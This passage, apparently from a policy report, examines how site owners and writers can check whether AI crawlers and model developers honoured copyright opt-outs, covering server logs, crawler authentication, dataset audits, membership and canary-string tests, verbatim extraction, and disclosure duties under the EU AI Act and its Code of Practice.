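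| Monday, 3 pm | 4 hours old, with the new rule | ExampleBot's operator had the refusal, and the crawler fetched the page anyway |
| Sunday, 5 pm | 26 hours old, without the new rule | ExampleBot relied on a copy it should have replaced |
| None | Unknown | ExampleBot may never have asked, or its request may not have reached this server |

A log can prove that a crawler disobeyed a rule, but only if it shows more than the fetch itself. The second row is the strongest case. Even there, the operator could answer that one of its machines downloaded the new file and another, which didn't have the file yet, fetched the article. That technical delay would explain the breach, but the crawler would still have broken a rule its operator already had.

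The problem in the last row is common on ordinary websites. Companies such as Cloudflare can answer requests from copies stored in their networks, and those requests never appear in the site's log. Chen and colleagues avoided this by turning off such storage on one test site and running the other without an intermediary.

An investigator can avoid most of the uncertainty by ignoring the first 24 hours after a change. From noon on Tuesday, any copy of robots.txt that the standard still allows ExampleBot to use contains the new rule. Some fetchers update much faster. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude-User requested robots.txt again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a fetch that broke the new rule seven hours after the change would not fit that pattern. According to PPC Land, OpenAI states in its documentation that its search systems can take roughly 24 hours to adjust.

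The 24 hours are a technical convention, and Article 4(3) has no such grace period. The hotel's refusal was online from noon, so ExampleBot could follow the standard at 7 pm and still copy an article whose rights had been reserved. Its operator would presumably argue that a refusal is not made "in an appropriate manner" until crawlers have had a normal opportunity to read it. The log can show the relevant times, but not whether that argument is legally correct.

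### Proving who sent a request

As with CCBot, a site can expose many impostors by checking a visitor's network address against the operator's published list. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* lists 21 real crawlers, only nine of which had published addresses at the time. The check also cannot detect a crawler that does not give its name.

Chen and colleagues traced 8,286 requests to xAI, which they recognised only by tags in the web addresses. The requests came from 7,774 IP addresses in about 1,260 networks and had the user agents of ordinary Mac browsers. On the hotel's site, they would look like visits from prospective guests. Tags work for assistants because a tester can give an assistant a specific web address to open, but a training crawler chooses its own pages.

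Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports and an IETF working group is drafting, would replace the address check with a cryptographic signature. The crawler signs selected details of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and the site checks the signature against the operator's public key. An impostor that copied GPTBot's name could not produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key.

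The signature proves that whoever controls the key authorised the request. If the hotel stores the signature and the signed details, others can check them later without trusting the hotel, which could have invented an unsigned log entry. The signature proves only what the crawler signed. If that was just the website's name and the time, it proves a visit to the site but not that the crawler fetched the hiking article.

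A valid signature does not show why the crawler fetched the page or whether it obeyed robots.txt. The scheme also does not help against crawlers that do not sign, because an unsigned request could come from a guest's browser, an old search engine or a crawler whose operator would rather stay anonymous. The hotel could block all unsigned requests, but that would block its human visitors too. Web Bot Auth therefore mainly protects honest operators from impostors and makes it easier to hold those operators to their promises.

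Whether AI agents must identify themselves is also in dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a case in which a retailer obtained a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside its customers' accounts. The dispute was mainly about the developer's decision not to announce in the user-agent string that an AI agent was active. A US federal appeals court set the injunction aside in August 2026, which ended the interim ban but did not establish a general right to stay anonymous.

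### Artists without a server

All these methods require access to a server, which many rightholders do not have. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78% used one of eight hosting services. Only one of the eight, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. Artists using the other seven cannot change a rule at will and compare the logs from before and after.

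The researchers also surveyed 203 artists. About two thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% earned money from their art. 59% of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a description of a mechanism for keeping AI crawlers off their sites, more than 97% said they would want to use it. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked artists to pass the survey on, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to respond. Still, this bias is unlikely to explain why so many had never heard of robots.txt.

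Among those who had not, 75% said they would probably use it after the researchers explained it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. This doubt was largely justified for the apps in ChatGPT's store but excessive for the large training crawlers, most of which obeyed in the researchers' own test.

Another 38 artists already knew about robots.txt and had their own websites. Of these, 27 had not used it against AI crawlers, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

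Far fewer artists had opted out on their websites than the survey answers would suggest. Only 49 of the 293 artists on Squarespace (17%) had turned on its switch against AI crawlers, and none of the artists who paid for Wix had edited their robots.txt file. The survey respondents and the website owners were different people, so the gap does not show that particular artists failed to act on their wishes. The researchers suspect that many artists do not know about these settings or understand them. Squarespace's switch, for instance, did not mention robots.txt or list the crawlers it covered.

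### After the fetch

Even a complete log with verified crawler names doesn't show what happens after the server sends a page. Chen and colleagues could follow their pages a little further because they had hidden unguessable codes in them. If a service's answer contained the right code, the service must have read that part of the page.

In the tests, OpenAI's fetcher downloaded files in four formats, including Markdown and Word documents, and then reported that it did not support those formats. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also kept pages they had fetched for one customer and used them to answer others. OpenAI usually reused a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could rely on an old copy for a day or more. A single fetch recorded in the hotel's log could therefore have been used in no answers or in hundreds.

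Some uses leave no entry in a site's server log. PPC Land notes that an AI service can take the title and a few sentences of an article from a search engine's results page without visiting the site. If a company downloads the hotel's page from Common Crawl, the hotel's log shows Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, but not the company.

The codes worked because the assistants answered within minutes and repeated the text exactly. Training happens later and blends a page with billions of others, so detecting it requires examining the datasets and the finished models.

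A crawler's name does not reliably indicate its purpose. In the tests for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Meta used the names FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent both for collecting training data and for answering users. Google and Apple each use the same crawlers to collect pages for search and for AI training. Blocking such a crawler also removes a site from search, and *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability.

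To refuse only training, the site has to disallow Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt. Three names on the researchers' list belong to no real crawler, and these are two of them. By disallowing them, the site asks Google or Apple not to train AI on the pages their ordinary crawlers collect. If the hotel disallows Google-Extended, Googlebot will keep fetching the hiking article, and the hotel's log will look the same whether or not Google uses the article for training.

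## What datasets and trained models reveal about reserved works

An investigator checking whether the hiking article became training data can examine a published dataset much more easily than a finished model.

### Auditing an open dataset

Many open text datasets are filtered copies of Common Crawl, and their entries often keep each page's web address and crawl date. An auditor can use these to work out which opt-out signals the site was sending when Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copied the page.

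1. Take the address and the crawl date from the dataset entry.
2. Find the archived copies of the site's robots.txt from just before and just after that date, either in Common Crawl's own collection or in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages.
3. Apply the rules of RFC 9309 to work out which crawlers the file disallowed from that address.
4. Check Common Crawl's stored record of the page for signals that arrive with it, such as a TDMRep header.

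Suppose a dataset contains a copy of the hotel's page from 12 August. The archives hold a robots.txt from 10 August without a refusal and one from 14 September with the two lines against CCBot. The hotel had therefore almost certainly not refused when CCBot copied the page. If the copy were from 1 September, the auditor could not tell whether the hotel had refused by then, because the lines are undated and the hotel could have added them on any day between the two captures.

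The archives are also incomplete. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) traces when 20 large websites began to disallow AI crawlers, using monthly copies of their robots.txt files from 2016 to 2025. It omits *The Guardian*, whose files were unavailable through the Internet Archive. Records for small websites, such as a hotel's, are likely to be less complete.

An audit of this kind should find hardly any pages that CCBot copied against a rule naming it, since CCBot follows such rules. It will find pages from sites that disallowed GPTBot at the time but allowed CCBot, and pages from sites that opted out later. Neither is a clear breach, because it is unsettled whether such opt-outs cover CCBot's copy.

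The auditor also has to search the dataset for the article's text, in case the travel forum's copy is there. The same page can be in several datasets. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a Swiss language model, describes the model's English sources as partially overlapping selections from Common Crawl. If the maker of one selection deletes the article, it stays in any others that include it and in every copy downloaded before the deletion. For image datasets such as LAION's, the auditor also has to check when each developer downloaded the pictures, because these datasets list addresses and each developer downloads the pictures separately.

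Deleting the article from a dataset does not change models that have already learned from it. Developers can try to adjust a finished model so that it "unlearns" the article. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that developers first need to know which examples to remove, and that the adjustment can make the model worse at other things.

### Removal requests to Common Crawl

A rightholder who finds an article in Common Crawl's archive can ask for its removal. The organisation's executive director describes what happens next in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), a reply to an article in *The Atlantic* that accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers. Editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity, so Common Crawl leaves them unchanged. It drops the article's address from later crawls and makes it inaccessible through its public search tools.

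Skrenta says that a search returning "no captures" does not confirm that the page is gone. Skrenta denies that this is deceptive, arguing that the tools exist for efficient searching, not for legally confirming a removal.

*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its content. The newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI put this at no fewer than 16 million unique records. That November, a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land reports that *The Atlantic*'s reporter later found many *Times* articles still in the archive, and that the spokesperson then said the paper understood from Common Crawl that it had deleted "the majority" of the content. Even this is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit. If a large newspaper in the middle of a lawsuit could be wrong for two years about whether its content had been removed, the hiking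 writer has little chance of getting it right.

Publishers have since become more insistent. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, wrote to Common Crawl regarding 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), the Alliance asked Common Crawl to honour removal requests for dozens of websites. The Alliance's announcement, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, also demands measures to keep AI companies from using publishers' content in the archive. MediaPost reports that the Alliance wants Common Crawl's opt-out registry to carry a clear warning against unauthorised use.

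A second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June (Tobitt 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). In it, the group alleges that Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying and only later raised technical issues, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*.

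The publishers' complaint is fair, but deleting the files entirely would also destroy evidence. The old files are the best public record of what AI developers could have downloaded and when, and an auditor needs them for the procedure above. Common Crawl could preserve most of this evidence by replacing the files with versions that keep only the address, the date and a digital fingerprint of each deleted page.

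### Applying current opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl applies a refusal from the next crawl onwards. A dataset team can also apply the refusal to everything it has already collected, as the Apertus team did. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025.

The team ranked web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large datasets made from Common Crawl. In January 2025 it downloaded robots.txt from every domain it could still reach among the top million for English and the top million for other languages. If a site disallowed any of eleven AI crawlers, or all crawlers, the team removed its content from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. The main English dataset shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, or about 8%, and the multilingual one from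 47 to 45 trillion, or about 4%.

The Apertus team interpreted opt-outs in site owners' favour, excluding even sites that disallowed only GPTBot, the crawler of OpenAI, which has nothing to do with the project. Of the removed English documents that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list by crawler, 82% were on sites that disallowed GPTBot and only 64% on sites that disallowed CCBot, the crawler that had collected the pages. (The counts are far too small to account for 400 billion tokens, so they probably come from a sample.) If the team had checked only for rules against CCBot, it would have kept more than a third of these documents.

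However, the filter missed some opt-outs, so the report's claim that the team excluded documents "whenever their owners have opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt" is a little too strong. The team checked robots.txt only for the top million domains, which may well leave out a small hotel's site. If a site had gone offline or its robots.txt was unavailable, the team treated its pages as usable, so a publisher's opt-out from 2023 no longer counted if the publisher closed down in 2024. The filter also didn't cover TDMRep or any opt-outs that site owners added after January 2025.

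Still, outsiders can check all of this, which is rare, because the project published its filtering code, data scripts and many intermediate versions of the models. The hiking writer could use these to find out whether the article was in the data. The writer would have to trust that the team trained on the data it describes. Repeating the whole training run would settle that, but the larger model took an estimated 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations on up to 4,096 processors. An auditor with less money could repeat a short stretch of training between two published versions and see whether the results roughly agree.

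### What obeying opt-outs costs

Whether other developers will filter like this depends partly on how much worse it makes their models. Fan and colleagues, who include several members of the Apertus team, measured this. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and made a second version without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version, so the two models differed only in their data.

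On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the reserved sites averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers per question, on which it scored 57.5% and the first model scored 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the second model was behind by about 0.3 points on average. With one training run per dataset, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

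The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This cut about another 4% of the tokens but hardly changed the scores, even on questions about recent events and political claims. However, the model trained without the reserved sites was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified facts.

Medicine was the only subject where the reserved pages clearly seemed to help. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded reserved sites, then trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. But adding mathematics and science pages instead also raised the second score, to 45.6%, so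 perhaps half of that gain had little to do with medicine.

These results support the view that a developer can obey robots.txt with little loss in performance, but the models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the gap stays small at full size. The experiment also replaced the excluded text with other text. There was enough of it because each model was trained on only 100 billion tokens from a pool of more than four trillion. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find would have no replacement, so it would lose quantity as well as variety.

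The gap is small partly because much of the reserved content remained in the dataset after the sites were excluded. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the dataset for documents that share a run of 50 words or tokens with pages from three of the excluded sites.

| Excluded site | Matching documents before filtering | After filtering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
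| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

Removing every page of *The New York Times* removed only a quarter of the documents that share a passage with the newspaper. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. The table overstates the problem for the other two sites, because Medical Xpress itself republishes text from elsewhere and most Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites.

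The small performance gap between models trained with and without reserved works also means that someone checking a company's conduct cannot tell from benchmark results which kind of model it is selling.

### Testing a closed model by its loss

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data. They may describe how they filtered it, but Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, find that the EU's arrangements rely on trusting these descriptions, and that no tool exists to confirm that a filter worked. Unless a court or regulator compels access to the data, outsiders can examine only the model.

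The usual way to question a model about its training data is a membership test based on its loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a text is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

```
loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]
```

If the model gives each token of the hiking article a probability of one in eight, the loss is log 8, or about 2.1. If it gives each token one in four, the loss is about 1.4. Training lowers the loss on the texts a model is trained on, so a low loss on the article is a reason to suspect that the model was trained on it.

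It is hard to decide what counts as a low loss. An article in plain prose about well-known trails will have a low loss in almost any model. The writer would need to know what the loss would have been if the model hadn't been trained on the article, and finding out would require retraining the model without it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) centres its argument on this problem. To convince a judge, a claimant has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a developer who didn't train on the article. Measuring this false positive rate requires models trained without the article, which the claimant doesn't have.

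Researchers have tried to get around this with texts that the model cannot have seen, and Zhang and colleagues object to each substitute.

The simplest method is to compare the hiking article with articles published after the company stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention new events and may differ in topic or style, and a model can predict them less accurately for those reasons alone. Researchers can reduce the difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date, but this helps only writers who published in those weeks. It is also unreliable, since a company may have last visited a given site long before the official date, or may have added newer data later.

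A more ingenious idea is to compare the published article with the writer's unpublished drafts. This comparison is unreliable because drafts are usually less polished than the final text, and it would be unreliable even if they were equally polished. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages that use the name. Publication changes the rest of the web, which the model also learns from. The same thing could happen on a small scale if hikers began using the writer's nickname for a trail online.

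*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already reported a related weakness, that membership tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data. An accused company could run the claimant's test on such lookalikes in court and show how often it wrongly flags them. The test might flag the hiking article, for example, only because the training data contained a close paraphrase from another site.

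In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a test could work under ideal conditions. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a pool of web pages, so they knew which pages were in each model's training data. To test a page, they compared the target model's loss on it with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the page and some without.

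The test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training page above a random page from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. When models were trained on each page once and the amount of data suited their size, which is close to normal practice, the score never reached 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553. Repeated training on the same data raised the score, from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes for one mid-sized model.

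The test's most confident verdicts were more accurate, but still not reliable enough. Of the 1,000 pages it most strongly identified as training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, since half of the pool was training data. In a real claim, the share may be lower. If only one page in ten had been in the training data, a verdict of the same strength would be right about 22% of the time. Many individual verdicts could also flip when the researchers changed the random order in which the model read its data.

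The results might differ for commercial models, which are far larger. When Hayes and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, larger models were easier to test. But the testers in that experiment could train 128 comparable models, which no outsider can do, and tests without reference models have often done no better than guessing. A loss test might still help a publisher decide which company to investigate first, but it would be a mistake to offer it as proof.

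### Strings chosen by lot

Loss becomes good evidence if the rightholder prepares the comparison before the company collects the data. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this with a random string, sometimes called a canary or a copyright trap.

Suppose the hotel generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, such as "vK7qT2mX-418p", and picks one at random. It places that string in the code of the page with the hiking article, where crawlers will find it but visitors will not see it, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a company releases a new model, the hotel measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and counts a match if the planted string has the lowest loss.

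If the model has never seen the page, the chance of a match is 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the model ranks string 417 first for no good reason, because the page's string was drawn by lot and had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. In general, if the hotel counts any rank from 1 to *k* among *N* strings as a match, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The test doesn't require anyone to retrain the model or know anything about the company's data.

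The argument depends on the draw being random and on the string having no influence on the rest of the model's training data. Gibberish that only crawlers encounter meets the second condition well, but an invented trail name would not, since readers might repeat it. The hotel must also be able to prove that it made the draw beforehand. Otherwise it could wait for the model, see which string ranked first and claim to have planted that one. Depositing the list and the result of the draw with a notary would provide this proof.

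A 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match produces many false matches when many sites run the test. Suppose each of the 45,837 sites that Lawenda found opting out planted its own string, and all of them tested the same model, which was trained on none of their content. About 46 would find a match by chance. Each of the 46 could truthfully tell a court that the odds against its result were 1,000 to 1, but would be wrong to conclude that the company had trained on its content. With a million strings per site, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05 and the chance of any false match is below 5%, but each site has to make a million measurements.

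Sites can also benefit from testing together. If 100 of the 45,837 sites found a match when chance alone would produce about 46, the excess would be eight times the usual random variation, and the company would find it hard to deny that it had used pages from some of them. Nobody could tell which sites, because each match would be only slightly more likely to be genuine than false. A collecting society could organise such a test for its members, provided it reported all the results and not just the matches.

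A planted string can help show when a page was copied. If the hotel draws a new string on the day it adds its refusal to robots.txt, a match with the new string indicates that someone copied the page after the refusal, but a match with the old one doesn't establish whether the copying came before or after. The hotel could also show each crawler a different string. A match with the string it showed only to CCBot would suggest that the company got the page through Common Crawl. A claimant can't learn as much about how a work got into a model from any of the other methods.

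The test will often fail to detect training. A model trained on a string only once among trillions of tokens may not learn it noticeably, and a dataset team that extracts only a page's visible text will probably discard a hidden string. If someone pastes the article into a forum, the copy won't include the string. The claimant also needs the probabilities the model gives to each string, which an ordinary chatbot does not display. So a match is strong evidence of training, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the company left the page out. The hiking writer, who has no access to the hotel's server, would have to put the string in the article itself.

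Watermarking spreads the same idea over the whole text. A program randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and rewrites the text to use slightly more green ones. A statistical test with a known false positive rate can then detect whether a model also uses the green words unusually often. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this succeeded when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But 5% of a dataset as large as the one used for Apertus would be 750 billion tokens, far more than any writer will ever produce. Writers may also object to a program choosing their words.

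### Extracted passages

The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a work is output that reproduces it. If someone gives a model the first sentence of the hiking article and it continues with the next three paragraphs word for word, few judges will ask for statistical evidence as well. The Munich court in *GEMA v OpenAI* relied on output of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues explain why this is sounder than a loss test. The chance of a false match is roughly the number of prompts the claimant tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Suppose a model that was not trained on the article could predict each next token correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even a claimant who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match.

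The calculation fails for passages that have few plausible continuations. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats text from the prompt, its output does not show what it was trained on. A claimant should therefore use short prompts and look for long, distinctive passages. A summary of a book is not enough, because a model could have learned to produce it from reviews and encyclopedia entries. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books.

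A reproduced passage proves that some copy of it was in the training data, but not which copy. The model may have learned an article from a repost on a travel forum that carried no opt-out, and its output would look the same as if it had learned the article from a site that did. The passage also does not usually show when the company made its copy, unless the writer revised the article after opting out and the model reproduces the revised wording.

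Most works cannot be extracted from the models trained on them. Hayes and colleagues tried extraction on the 713 pages that their test had correctly identified as training data. They calculated that even the page most exposed to extraction would require about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting its passage once. They found no connection between how easily the test recognised a page and how easily the model reproduced it.

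An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that little of the text of ordinary news articles shows up in a model's output. They prompted their models with the openings of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and measured the longest stretch of each original that the model reproduced. The average was 23.1 for the model trained on the newspaper's pages and 21.3 for the model trained without them. On the same test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models ranged from 19.5 to 31.0, rising steadily with model size. The researchers could see the effect of the newspaper's pages by comparing their own two models, but someone who had only one of them and did not know its history could not have told from its score whether it had been trained on those pages.

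Developers can also deliberately make extraction harder. The Apertus team used Goldfish loss, a method that leaves about 2% of tokens out of the calculation that trains the model. The surrounding words determine which tokens are skipped, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps, and the model never learns to fill them from that passage. Apertus reproduced hardly any of the test passages word for word, even those it had been trained on 128 times. This protects authors from chatbots that reproduce their work verbatim. But a company that ignored every reservation could use the same method, and outsiders could then extract almost nothing from its model.

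## What developers must disclose and what regulators can inspect

A company that trained a model can look up what data it used, which outsiders have to infer from the model's output. The EU's AI Act requires the company to publish some of this information and to give the regulator more on request.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that put models suited to many different tasks on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text with the 2026 amendments, contains three duties that matter for reservations.

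Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technology. The provider does not have to publish the policy.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The provider must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

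Under Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act, a provider must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the provider obtained and selected it, according to the Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026), an opinion by France's highest administrative court. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risks, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary.

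Recital 106 of the Act extends the policy duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that EU copyright law itself should apply to training abroad if the model is available in the EU, and that the EU should bar models whose developers did not comply with that law.

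The two positions differ in who can act on a breach. Suppose a company copies the hiking article and trains its model in Texas. Under the recital's approach, the AI Office could object that the company's policy ignores European reservations, but the writer might have no claim under EU copyright law because the copying took place outside the EU. Under the Parliament's approach, the writer would have a claim.

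### What the AI Office will and will not check

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers kept the enforcement date in the 2026 amendments although the industry had asked for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

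The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also request corrective measures, and Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to assess compliance.

The AI Office will not use these considerable powers to check whether a model was trained on the hiking writer's article, which is the use that would help the writer most. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Office will supervise the summaries without assessing individual works or checking whether a model's training data included specific content. It can still fine a company for leaving the list of websites blank.

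The AI Office could still run checks that don't involve individual works. It could set up test websites, as the university researchers did, and compare a crawler's behaviour with its operator's copyright policy. It could also ask a company which opt-out formats its software recognises and test the software on sample pages. These checks would show whether the company's system works in general, which matters to far more rightholders than how it handled one article.

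### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

Providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. SCL reports that the Commission later approved the code as adequate for that purpose. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

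Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in summer 2025. Meta and xAI did not, according to Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a committee report to the French National Assembly. (xAI did sign the separate chapter on safety and security.)

The copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, contains five measures. It states that signing does not establish that a company complies with copyright law, and it leaves the interpretation of that law to the courts.

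Measure 1.1 of the Code commits signatories to describe their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone in the organisation responsible for it. The Code only encourages them to publish a summary.

Under **Measure 1.2**, on lawful access, signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, and to keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. An outsider could test the second promise fairly easily with the official lists of such sites and the sites' server logs, but the site operators are unlikely to share those logs.

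**Measure 1.3**, on reservations, commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. It also commits them to honouring other machine-readable formats that either a standards body has adopted or rightholders widely use and stakeholders have agreed on at EU level. The Commission has not finished its list of these protocols. Until it does, a signatory that ignores a TDMRep header can argue that the Code does not yet require it to read one.

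Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how those crawlers handle robots.txt, and let rightholders subscribe to automatic notices of changes. Anyone who archives the notices will have the dated records needed to interpret an old robots.txt file.

Measure 1.3 covers only crawling by signatories or on their behalf. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft for dealing mostly with crawled data, and the final text has the same limit. If a signatory downloads the hotel's page from Common Crawl, the measure does not require it to check the hotel's robots.txt. The Code adds only that copyright law, including the rules on reservations, still applies to data that third parties collected.

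**Measure 1.4** commits signatories to take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Like the Apertus team's Goldfish loss, these technical steps leave outsiders with less evidence that a work was used in training.

**Measure 1.5** commits signatories to name a contact for rightholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter. They must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

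A complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The hotel can meet this condition if its server log shows a genuine GPTBot fetching a page two days after the hotel disallowed it. The hiking writer has no log and cannot substantiate a complaint about training without the information the complaint is meant to obtain. The company also judges complaints about its own conduct, and the measure sets no deadline in days. The European Parliament has urged signatories to publish their policies and operate a time-bound complaint procedure that gives rightholders effective redress.

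### Following a small site through the training-data summary

The public summary is the only document in which every provider must describe its training data to outsiders. It covers data used at any stage of training, but not pages a chatbot fetches while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

The template requires the most detail about data that the provider crawled itself. The provider must name its crawlers and describe their purposes, their behaviour, the months in which they collected data, and the kinds of websites they visited. It must also list the top 10% of the domains whose content it used for training, by amount of content. A small or medium-sized company lists only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the 1,000 limit applies to any crawl of more than 20,000 domains.

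Suppose a large company trained a model on pages its crawler collected from 30 million domains. It would have to list 3 million of them. The hotel's site, which has only 20 short pages, is not on the list. The owner can't tell whether the site is among the 27 million domains the company used but did not have to name, or whether the crawler never visited it. A small firm with the same data would have to list only 1,000 domains.

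The hotel's page could also have reached the model by another route, and the template treats each one differently.

| How the company got the page | What its summary must contain | What the hotel's owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Its own crawler, with the hotel in the largest 10% | The hotel's domain name | The company trained on something from the site |
| Its own crawler, with the hotel below the threshold | The crawler's name, the collection period and the types of site | Nothing about the hotel |
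| A large public dataset such as Common Crawl | The dataset's name and a link, but no domains | The page may have been in the data, if the archive contains it |
| A private dataset from a data broker | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually nothing |
| A user who pasted the article into the company's chatbot | Whether the company trained on such conversations | Nothing about the article |

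In the Common Crawl case, the owner can at least look for the page in the archive. The provider must name and link to any large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. If the provider used only part of a dataset, it must describe in general terms how it selected that part. The owner could not tell from a sentence such as "we removed low-quality pages" whether the provider considered the hotel's page low-quality.

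Maurel complains that the Commission never explained why it chose 10%, and that the threshold keeps rightholders from finding out whether a company used their work. The list is more informative for large publishers. It ranks domains by size, so the named 10% probably account for most of the text, and a newspaper with hundreds of thousands of articles will usually find its domain on the list.

A site's entry on the list is an admission by the company that its crawled data includes content from that site. Suppose the hotel's robots.txt disallowed the company's crawler from 2024 onwards, web archives confirm this, and the summary gives a collection period from January 2025 to June 2026. The company would have to explain how it got the content. If the hotel had added its refusal in September 2025, the entry would prove much less, because the company could have collected everything before then.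 The template does not ask when each domain was crawled or what opt-out signal the crawler found there.

The list also gives only the main domain of each site, such as "example.com". If the writer's blog is at writer.bloghost.com, the summary will show only bloghost.com, a domain shared by everyone who publishes there.

In a separate part of the template, the provider describes what it did to respect reservations, including which opt-out formats were honoured by it and by third parties that supplied datasets. The provider's own statement therefore includes a description of Common Crawl's practices. An outsider can test whether a crawler honours the listed formats today, but has to trust the provider about what it did during the collection period.

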